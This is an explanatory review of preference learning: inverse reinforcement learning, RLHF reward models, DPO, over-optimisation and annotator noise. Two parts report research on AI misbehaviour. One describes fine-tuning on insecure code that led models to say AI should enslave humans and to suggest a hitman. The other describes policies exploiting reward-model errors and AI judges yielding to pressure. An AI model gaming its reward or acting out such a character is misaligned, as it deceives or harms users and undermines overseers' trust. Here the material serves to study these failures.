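Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid copying a person's mistakes if it can identify which actions were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to identify them. The paper describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function that represents what the person wants, and p is a planner that turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

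Suppose Maria uses a machine that sells coffee and tea, and she always presses the coffee button. At least three pairs fit:

| What Maria wants | How she chooses | What she presses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Always picks what she wants most | Coffee | Coffee |
| Tea | Always picks what she wants least | Coffee | Tea |
| Neither in particular | Presses coffee whatever she wants | Coffee | Either |

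Watching Maria for longer doesn't help. If the machine adds hot chocolate and she switches to it, the second reading still fits, because she could like hot chocolate least of all and always choose the drink she likes least. In general, reversing both the reward function R and the planner p leaves behaviour in every situation unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. A helper that knows nothing about p therefore can't rule out any R. Whatever it does, its regret (the value it loses compared with the best policy) will be at least half of the worst possible for some R.

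Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The reversed pair needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the true one. The third reading is probably simpler than the truth, because a realistic account of Maria has to include the exact size of each of her biases. For example, it would have to cover the fact that an irrelevant number seen beforehand shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim about the third reading is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a programming language that doesn't have the right answer built in.

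Nobody who watched Maria would conclude that she wanted tea. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation alone. These assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a roughly sensible way to pursue them.

One such assumption is enough to rule out a Maria who always errs, but other cases are harder. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and Bob has been betting as if he held that pair. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence. Her goals in the two cases are opposite, but she is reasonable in both. How she reached the decision would distinguish them, which is one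 reason for interest in brain recordings. Even with recordings, an observer would need to know which part of the process represented the cards and which represented Bob.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Designers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they pick better options more often. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the person and β is a positive number that is larger for more consistent people. If Maria presses coffee nine times out of ten, β times the difference in value between coffee and tea must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. Coffee must then be worth more to her, which rules out the reading in which she wants tea. A designer could also assume part of Maria's goal in advance, such as that she doesn't want to burn herself, or ask her which choices she regrets and assume that her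 answers are sound. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's accounts of their own values shift with details as trivial as question order.

A wrong assumption about a person can do more harm than the person's irrationality itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a small reward nearby without noticing a large one further away. A robot that assumes the person plans far ahead concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. In random test environments and a simulated driving task, using the wrong model of the person hurt inference far more than differences in the kind of irrationality did. Being wrong about which options the person had is also dangerous, and in the extreme case the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper who was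 effectively unable to judge a cheaper product on its merits buys the one in flashy packaging, and a robot that doesn't realise this learns that the shopper values flashy packaging.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a model of a person must be to infer their reward from their behaviour. The paper proves that, with continuous actions, it is always possible to construct a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This construction distorts behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The paper also proves that, under a smoothness condition called log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average gap between the true and assumed behaviour,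 where c measures how sharply the data distinguish one reward from another. Halving that gap therefore halves the bound. Roughly, the condition holds if making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it more likely to choose vanilla.

Hong and colleagues also found that small modelling errors did not lead to large reward errors in simple grid environments and a lunar landing game, partly using demonstrations from real people. But they assume that a correct model of the person would identify one true reward, so their results do not address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much error several common models of behaviour tolerate, and concludes that removing all ambiguity about the reward is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

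The problem also arises with users who are still learning what they like. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options that each succeed at some fixed rate. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The options then appear to succeed 90% and 70% of the time, so this user chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if those were the true rates. Someone who sees only the choices can only guess which of the two users made them.

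An observer who can intervene can gather more evidence. If the bias is confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict what they already believe, the observer can make a user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will stop choosing it, while a biased one will continue. This test can't identify a user who simply overlooks some successes, because that user sees failures as accurately as an unbiased one does. The test also relies on an assumed rule for how users choose, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. Few people would also welcome an assistant that sabotaged their choices to study them.

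### What a language model learns from examples

Language models are mostly trained to imitate demonstrations, and a written answer leaves out most of the thinking behind it. If a contractor looks up the date of a treaty and puts it in an answer, the demonstration doesn't include the search. A model that has already learned the date is trained to state what it has learned, but one that hasn't may learn to produce a plausible date with the same confidence. In the second case the expert has information that the learner lacks, which Rohatgi and colleagues list among the reasons a model may be unable to represent its expert. Contractors can also write out their reasoning, but they will leave out whatever they did without noticing.

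People also can't demonstrate tasks that are beyond their ability, and imitation is guaranteed at best to match the expert. The Go program AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became the stronger player. It could learn without them because the rules of Go determine who won. For tasks without such a rule, imitative amplification tries to get better demonstrations than a person could give alone by letting the demonstrator use the model's help.

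A less expected danger is that a model may learn much more from a narrow set of examples than intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which requests for help were answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any comment. The model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also behaved differently in conversations unrelated to code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to someone fed up with their husband. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

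Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most telling comparison is that training on the same insecure code did little damage when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples seem to reveal. If so, fine-tuning has something in common with inverse reinforcement learning, because the model picks up a character that would explain the answers and then acts in character elsewhere.

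The effect doesn't depend on code. In another experiment, researchers trained models on 14,927 number sequences from a model that had been told to be evil, after removing those instructions from the data. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often. These models gave misaligned answers mainly when the question had the same format as the training data. Other researchers got misalignment rates of up to 40% by training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In an open model, misalignment kept growing along with coding skill, so stopping training early is not a simple fix.

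These results give some reason for concern about ordinary demonstration data, but they have limits. GPT-4o did the grading, and most of the training sets were at least partly machine-written. One follow-up that used incorrect answers written by people also found broad misalignment, but it was mixed with incoherence. The same follow-up found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and that a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. A few careless contractors among 40 would probably not make a model malicious, but a whole dataset with the same hidden fault might.

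### The case against copying observed behaviour

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) call alignment empirical if it targets observed human behaviour, and prescriptive if it targets principles that people have stated in advance. They oppose using empirical alignment, including RLHF, before a system is released unless it is strictly necessary.

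Part of their argument comes from survey research. The people who supply data differ from the people the system will affect, and some relevant facts about them never enter the dataset. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce the resulting errors, and training builds them into the model, where they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned. People also react to AI systems, so the behaviour a system learned from may change once the system is in use.

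Observed behaviour can also fall short of people's own standards. Most people accept that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water, yet in experiments with many options they often break this rule, in effect choosing water over tea. An AI that imitated them faithfully would copy the inconsistency. Rodemann and colleagues propose building the rule into the algorithm that asks people for their preferences, so that once a person has given the first two, it infers that they prefer tea to water instead of asking.

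The paper supports this with a small case study of two methods for choosing words from the probabilities produced by an older model, GPT-2 XL. The first method scored higher, 87 to 83, on an empirical measure of how closely the output resembles human writing. The second scored higher, 90 to 82, on a prescriptive measure of how coherent and varied the text is. Human evaluators agreed with the prescriptive measure, preferring the second method about two thirds of the time for coherence and about 60% of the time for fluency.

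The case study shows that resemblance to human text is a poor proxy for quality, but it also relies on people's judgements of which text was good. That reliance points to the best reply, which Sophie Bridgers makes in an online exchange about human values. She argues that people are by definition the source of information about those values. If nobody would endorse an action even under the best conditions for judging it, it isn't in line with human values, so checking alignment requires human input of some kind. Rodemann and colleagues themselves acknowledge a more practical reply, that training on human data works. InstructGPT, for example, did better than much larger models at what its users wanted.

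Their argument is strongest against treating raw behaviour as the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports this part of it, since behaviour implies nothing about goals until someone adds a principle. Their argument is much weaker as a case for doing without observation, because the principles also have to come from people and leave most questions open. For example, a principle of consistency requires that Maria not choose in circles, but we can learn only from Maria that she likes coffee.

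## Turning comparisons into a reward

Most RLHF systems treat a contractor who picks one bear story over another as noisily rational, like Maria at the drinks machine. For choices between two options, they use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a number r, its reward. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

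P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 73% and a difference of 3 into 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from an older theory of choice, in which a person perceives each option's reward with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment.

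Comparisons between answers show only the differences in their rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A bear story with a score of 2 isn't necessarily better liked than a tax explanation with a score of 1, because nobody compared the two. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

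A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, it scores the preferred answer w and the rejected answer l, and training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(w) − r(l))

This loss is 0.05 if the preferred answer is ahead by 3 points, 0.31 if it is ahead by 1, 1.31 if it is behind by 1, and 3.05 if it is behind by 3. Confident mistakes therefore have the largest effect on training. Suppose 80% of people prefer story A to story B. The average loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.8, which makes the gap between the stories' rewards ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

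The 2017 experiments applied the same loss to one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People needed three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward function.

### Training the policy on the scores

For a prompt x and an answer y, reinforcement learning trains the policy π to maximise the score minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

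average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, π₀, by averaging log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers the policy writes. If training has raised the probability of a story from 0.1 to 0.4, the log ratio for that story is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the penalty lowers its reward by 1.39β. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that training with this penalty stayed stable, while an objective that made no reference to the starting model was fragile.

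The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, the best policy writes them in the ratio exp(1.39/β) to 1. With β = 1 this is 4 to 1, the same as the split among people. With β = 0.5 it is 16 to 1. With β = 0.05, the value used in most runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), it is about a trillion to one. A small penalty therefore makes the policy write A almost every time, even though 20% of people prefer B.

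Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it, and reinforcement learning instead approaches the best policy by trial and error. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. It then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

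### Leaving out the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula for the best policy around. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry loss then contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply:

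−log σ(β · log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β · log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on this loss, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has so far doubled the probability of story A and halved that of story B. The implied reward gap is 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, which corresponds to two thirds of people preferring A. In the comparisons, 80% prefer A, so training continues until the odds of A over B have risen by a factor of 16, the same shift as in reinforcement learning with the same β.

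In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at summarising and single-turn dialogue, and was much simpler to run. But DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning scores the policy's current answers, although those scores may be wrong. DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and its weaknesses.

### What wrong labels do

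Now suppose that 20% of the labels for stories A and B flip at random, because labellers get tired or click the wrong button. A keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of B's, so its observed share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The fitted gap shrinks by almost half, to ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. A still ranks above B, and with enough labels it would at any flip rate below 50%.

Developers mostly check reward models by their accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks in the same order as people did. Because accuracy depends only on the order, a reward model with a gap of 1.39 and one with a gap of 0.75 both reach 80% on correct test labels for this pair. If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, both reach 68%, and a developer can't tell from that number whether the labellers were careless or disagreed. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), corrupting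 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

The size of the gaps does matter once training starts. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores among answers the policy is likely to write. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Training can therefore be very slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The same reward model may also suit one policy and not another, because different policies write different answers.

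Random flips shrink large gaps by a larger factor than small ones, so a developer can't correct for them by rescaling the scores, as GRPO does. Suppose 99% of people prefer a clean story to one that contains an insult. The gap is 4.60 on correct labels and 1.35 after 20% of them flip. Suppose also that two minor merits are each worth as much as the difference between A and B, and that rewards add up. On correct labels the merits are worth 2.77 together, too little to make up for the insult. On the corrupted labels they are worth 1.51, which is more than the insult takes away. A policy trained on these scores would therefore get a higher reward for a story with both merits and an insult than for a clean story with neither, even though every original pair is still in the right order.

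A developer who knew the error rate could correct for the errors. The 2017 experiments assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never went above 95%. Assuming 40% random answers, which is equivalent to flipping 20% of labels, would bring the gap between A and B back to 1.39. The right rate is hard to find, because a 68% share could also come from people answering carefully. Asking people twice gives some indication of the rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated comparisons after three days made the same choice only about two thirds of the time.

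### What a single score cannot hold

Even perfect labels may not fit on one scale. Three labellers rank three stories:

| Labeller | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Two of the three labellers prefer story A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each labeller is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. No scores can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The Bradley-Terry model fits these comparisons best when all three stories have the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair, although two thirds of the labellers agreed each time.

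One person's preferences can also form a circle. Suppose the table ranked the stories by plot, language and humour instead of by Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's preferences. A reader who chose whichever story was better on two of the three would go in the same circle. *ELSPR* (2025) describes this cause in AI judges. It also describes a second, which is that differences too small to notice in a single comparison can add up.

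*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. With three or more labellers and many answers, at least one cycle is almost certain under a standard model of how rankings vary, though cycles can still be uncommon. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges on long answers and found cycle rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

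Developers can treat cycles as errors or as information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form a cycle that conflicts with a trusted reward model. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead add a second component to the score so that it can represent A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They then look for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. For the three stories, this policy writes each one a third of the time. With a small model, the extra component improved results on a standard test of reward models by 1.23%, so cycles probably account for only a little of what ordinary reward models get wrong.

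Groups that want opposite things are a more serious problem, which can occur without any cycle. If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, the fitted gap is 0.41 in favour of short answers, the same as if every user wanted short answers 60% of the time. With a small β, the policy writes short answers for everyone. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes this result as "the majority wins" and points out that standard methods treat disagreement as noise.

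Fitting several reward functions instead of one may help. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a mixture of Bradley-Terry models recovered separate, consistent rankings from a language model's seemingly circular choices. But Casper and colleagues cite a proof that a mixture of reward functions can't be identified from comparisons without further context. Developers would probably have to record who made each judgement and still decide whose preferences the model should follow.

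Comparisons also leave out how strongly someone prefers an answer. In an example from the same survey, an evaluator always values one kind of answer at 1. The evaluator values another kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merits in the other 60% and values it at 0. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons, although the second kind's average value is 4. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reduces this problem by asking annotators how strong their preference is and multiplying the loss accordingly. If a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one, the second kind wins with a total weight of 120 to 60 over 100 comparisons.

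### Over-optimisation

As the Atari agent trained against a frozen reward model, its score from that model rose while its game score collapsed. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimisation in detail. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against these models and tracked the gold model's score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest.

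The gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

- for best-of-n sampling, d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for instance, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. The team chose the first curve using values of n up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

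Random error explains part of this. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of a top-scoring answer's lead over the average answer is error. True quality would still rise with the score, but half as fast. For true quality to fall, the errors must be more harmful, such as large errors on unfamiliar answers.

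Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Surprisingly, the KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, and gave no better gold score for the same distance from the starting model. A 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. This may not hold for today's models, because NVIDIA's engineers have since seen more capable policies exploit reward models more.

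Overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. By the proposed rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Doubling the comparisons justifies increasing K by only ln 2, or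 about 0.69, and optimising further risks making answers worse.

The trend held when a third of the labels were wrong, although the fit was slightly looser. The experiments clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to M or its square root, but a plain logarithm fits almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a policy. Both they and Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of people, so these curves don't show when a real labeller would start to dislike the results.

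### Feedback, reward model, policy

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They call a problem tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. The table applies their scheme to some of the main problems and adds what has changed since 2023.

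| Where | Problem | View in 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | People make careless mistakes | Tractable | Eased: in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people and models together reached 93% agreement on objective and 84% on subjective questions, against 81% and 76% for people alone |
| Feedback | Comparisons omit strength of preference | Fundamental | Partly eased by strength ratings |
| Feedback | People cannot judge difficult work well | Fundamental | Unsolved by better reward models |
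| Reward model | One score cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | Newer models can represent cycles, but not settle whose wishes count |
| Reward model | Quality is hard to evaluate | Tractable | Partly eased: variance supplements accuracy |
| Reward model | Policies exploit its errors | Fundamental | Easier to predict, still present |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning is hard to run | Tractable | Eased by DPO and simpler algorithms |
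| Policy | Correct rewards in training can still lead to bad behaviour in use | Fundamental | Unsolved |

The clearest progress is on the tractable problems. To address the exploitation of reward models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends checking the finished system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. New judgements can reveal that a policy has exploited a flaw in the reward model, but they probably won't reveal a bias that the labellers share, such as a preference for long stories.

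## Unstable, biased and divided judgements

Labels can have faults even when annotators know enough to judge the answers. Annotators may prefer long stories, change their minds, react to the question's wording, favour answers that agree with them, or let a chatbot choose. Two careful people can also choose differently without either being wrong.

### Two hundred swapped answers

In choice blindness, people don't notice that someone has switched the option they chose. In the original experiments, people picked one of two faces, were given the other one, and explained why they had preferred it. They noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Wu tested whether choice blindness also occurs in the comparisons used in RLHF.

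Fifty people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a written justification. In four of the 20 trials, this page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, labelled as the participant's choice. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. In the swapped answer, Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate".

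Participants did not point out the swap in 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none of their four swaps. These figures reflect only objections that people wrote down at the time. Nine people who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. In 69 of the 182 trials, the justification fitted the answer the person had really chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. It fitted the swapped answer in 42 trials and was too vague to classify in 71.

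The experiment staged the swap after participants had chosen, whereas a real labelling platform would have stored their original choices correctly. An unnoticed swap therefore shows weak memory or weak commitment, not that the first choice was random. A more direct sign of noise is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The experiment does weaken the common quality check of asking annotators for a written reason, because people can write a fluent reason for a choice they never made.

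Wu put fifteen AI judges through a similar test. Each model compared 200 pairs and explained its choices. The experimenter then calmly told it that it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models' earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had them state their choices without reasons, four models accepted the false choice significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

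Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly named the model's choice but said the other answer was much better, the models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Judges in a training pipeline rarely have someone arguing with them, and newer models may give in less often. The result is more worrying for methods such as debate, in which the judge hears arguments meant to persuade it.

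### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

In a third experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on them. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 32.6%. As in the calculation for stories A and B, the gap shrank long before the order changed. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy was only 4.5 points lower. The reversals added to the errors already in the data, which Wu puts at 10–15%.

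Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal was nearly destroyed, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People probably waver most on close pairs, so their errors may do more damage than random ones. But Wu reversed every close pair, whereas someone guessing at random would get only about half of them wrong.

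Wu then tested whether reward models trained on corrupted labels select worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. Wu measured the quality of the selected answers with the reward model trained on uncorrupted labels. Selection by that same model improved the score by 0.335, and the gain fell to zero as corruption rose to 50%. The result at 50% is unsurprising, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The gain with uncorrupted labels is also partly circular, because the same model selected the answers and scored them.

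For all the corrupted reward models, including the one trained on pure noise, the highest score rose as the number of answers grew. This is inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, whatever the scores measure. A developer who watches only the reward model's own scores will therefore see them rise even if the answers aren't getting better.

Large labelling errors have gone unnoticed for months. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI ratings, that was found only when someone inspected the data by hand months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Statistical tests can detect even 10% corruption, but they require several trained models or a reference known to be clean.

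### Asking the same person again

Asking people the same question twice gives a rough estimate of how often their labels go against their usual choice. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68.0% of their choices. Someone who independently picks the same answer 80% of the time would repeat their choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the result is consistent with about one label in five going against a person's usual choice.

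People's stated confidence helps identify the weaker labels. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had called "much better" but only 58.6% of those called "slightly better". By the same calculation, they would make their usual choice about 85% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from ten people and 75 repeated comparisons.

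*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some responses don't express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, for cases where one person had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 where the ratings were at least 15 points apart, and sorted them into four kinds.

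| Kind of response | Share of the 44 cases | Example, with ratings out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 57% | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 32% | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Fault in the measurement | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 2% | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

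These are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. They also depend on the definitions, because the researchers counted a response as "no real opinion" when they saw nothing in the reply to have an opinion about.

Inconsistency matters more when the errors don't cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements make the data more permissive. But the gap could also arise because people who rate almost everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. In that case, excluding inconsistent annotators would partly mean excluding people with moderate views.

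Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a few questions in every dataset to check whether annotators answer consistently. Age, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't screen for it in advance. It is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

The evidence is better for asking several people to judge each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences, and compared different ways to measure strength. The data had four annotators for each comparison. When strength was measured by agreement among the four, the reward model scored 3.0 points higher on a standard benchmark than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and it matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. When strength was measured by whether annotators called their preference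 slight or clear, the gain was 0.6 points, which could be chance, and measuring it by response time didn't help.

Wu also suggests deliberation, such as having annotators commit to explicit criteria before they choose, but did not test it. In *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark with human preferences in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that asking twelve AI judges to write out their reasons before a verdict did not consistently bring them closer to people's choices. Deliberation may help human annotators more, but that would need to be tested separately.

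### Wording, order and length

People can rate the same request very differently when it is reworded. One annotator in PluriHarms gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 70.8% of ratings differed by 15 points or less between requests with the same meaning, but 16.7% differed by more than 30.

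Annotators' judgements also depend on the question they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a simulated vehicle. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. It may collect more points in one clip but make better decisions on the way to the goal in the other. Which clip is "better" then depends on whether a person counts the points so far or judges the decisions, and the algorithm that learns from the labels has to assume that people did one or the other.

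Changing only the question moved people's answers towards the intended reading, though the effect was significant only for some readings and settings. Training people to apply a particular reading had a stronger effect, but when they applied the training to a new task, the effect disappeared for one of the readings, perhaps because this was too tiring. Developers can therefore use wording and training to get labels that fit their algorithm. A developer who pays no attention to the question may also be influencing the labels without knowing it. The experiment used driving clips, so the size of the effect may be different for chatbot answers.

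Order effects vary widely in size. In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange stopped listing equally scored answers by age and began shuffling them. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment and found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first. Paid annotators who compare just two answers seem less affected. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points, perhaps partly because stronger models had written more of the second answers. In the larger dataset that followed, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the average preference was almost exactly neutral.

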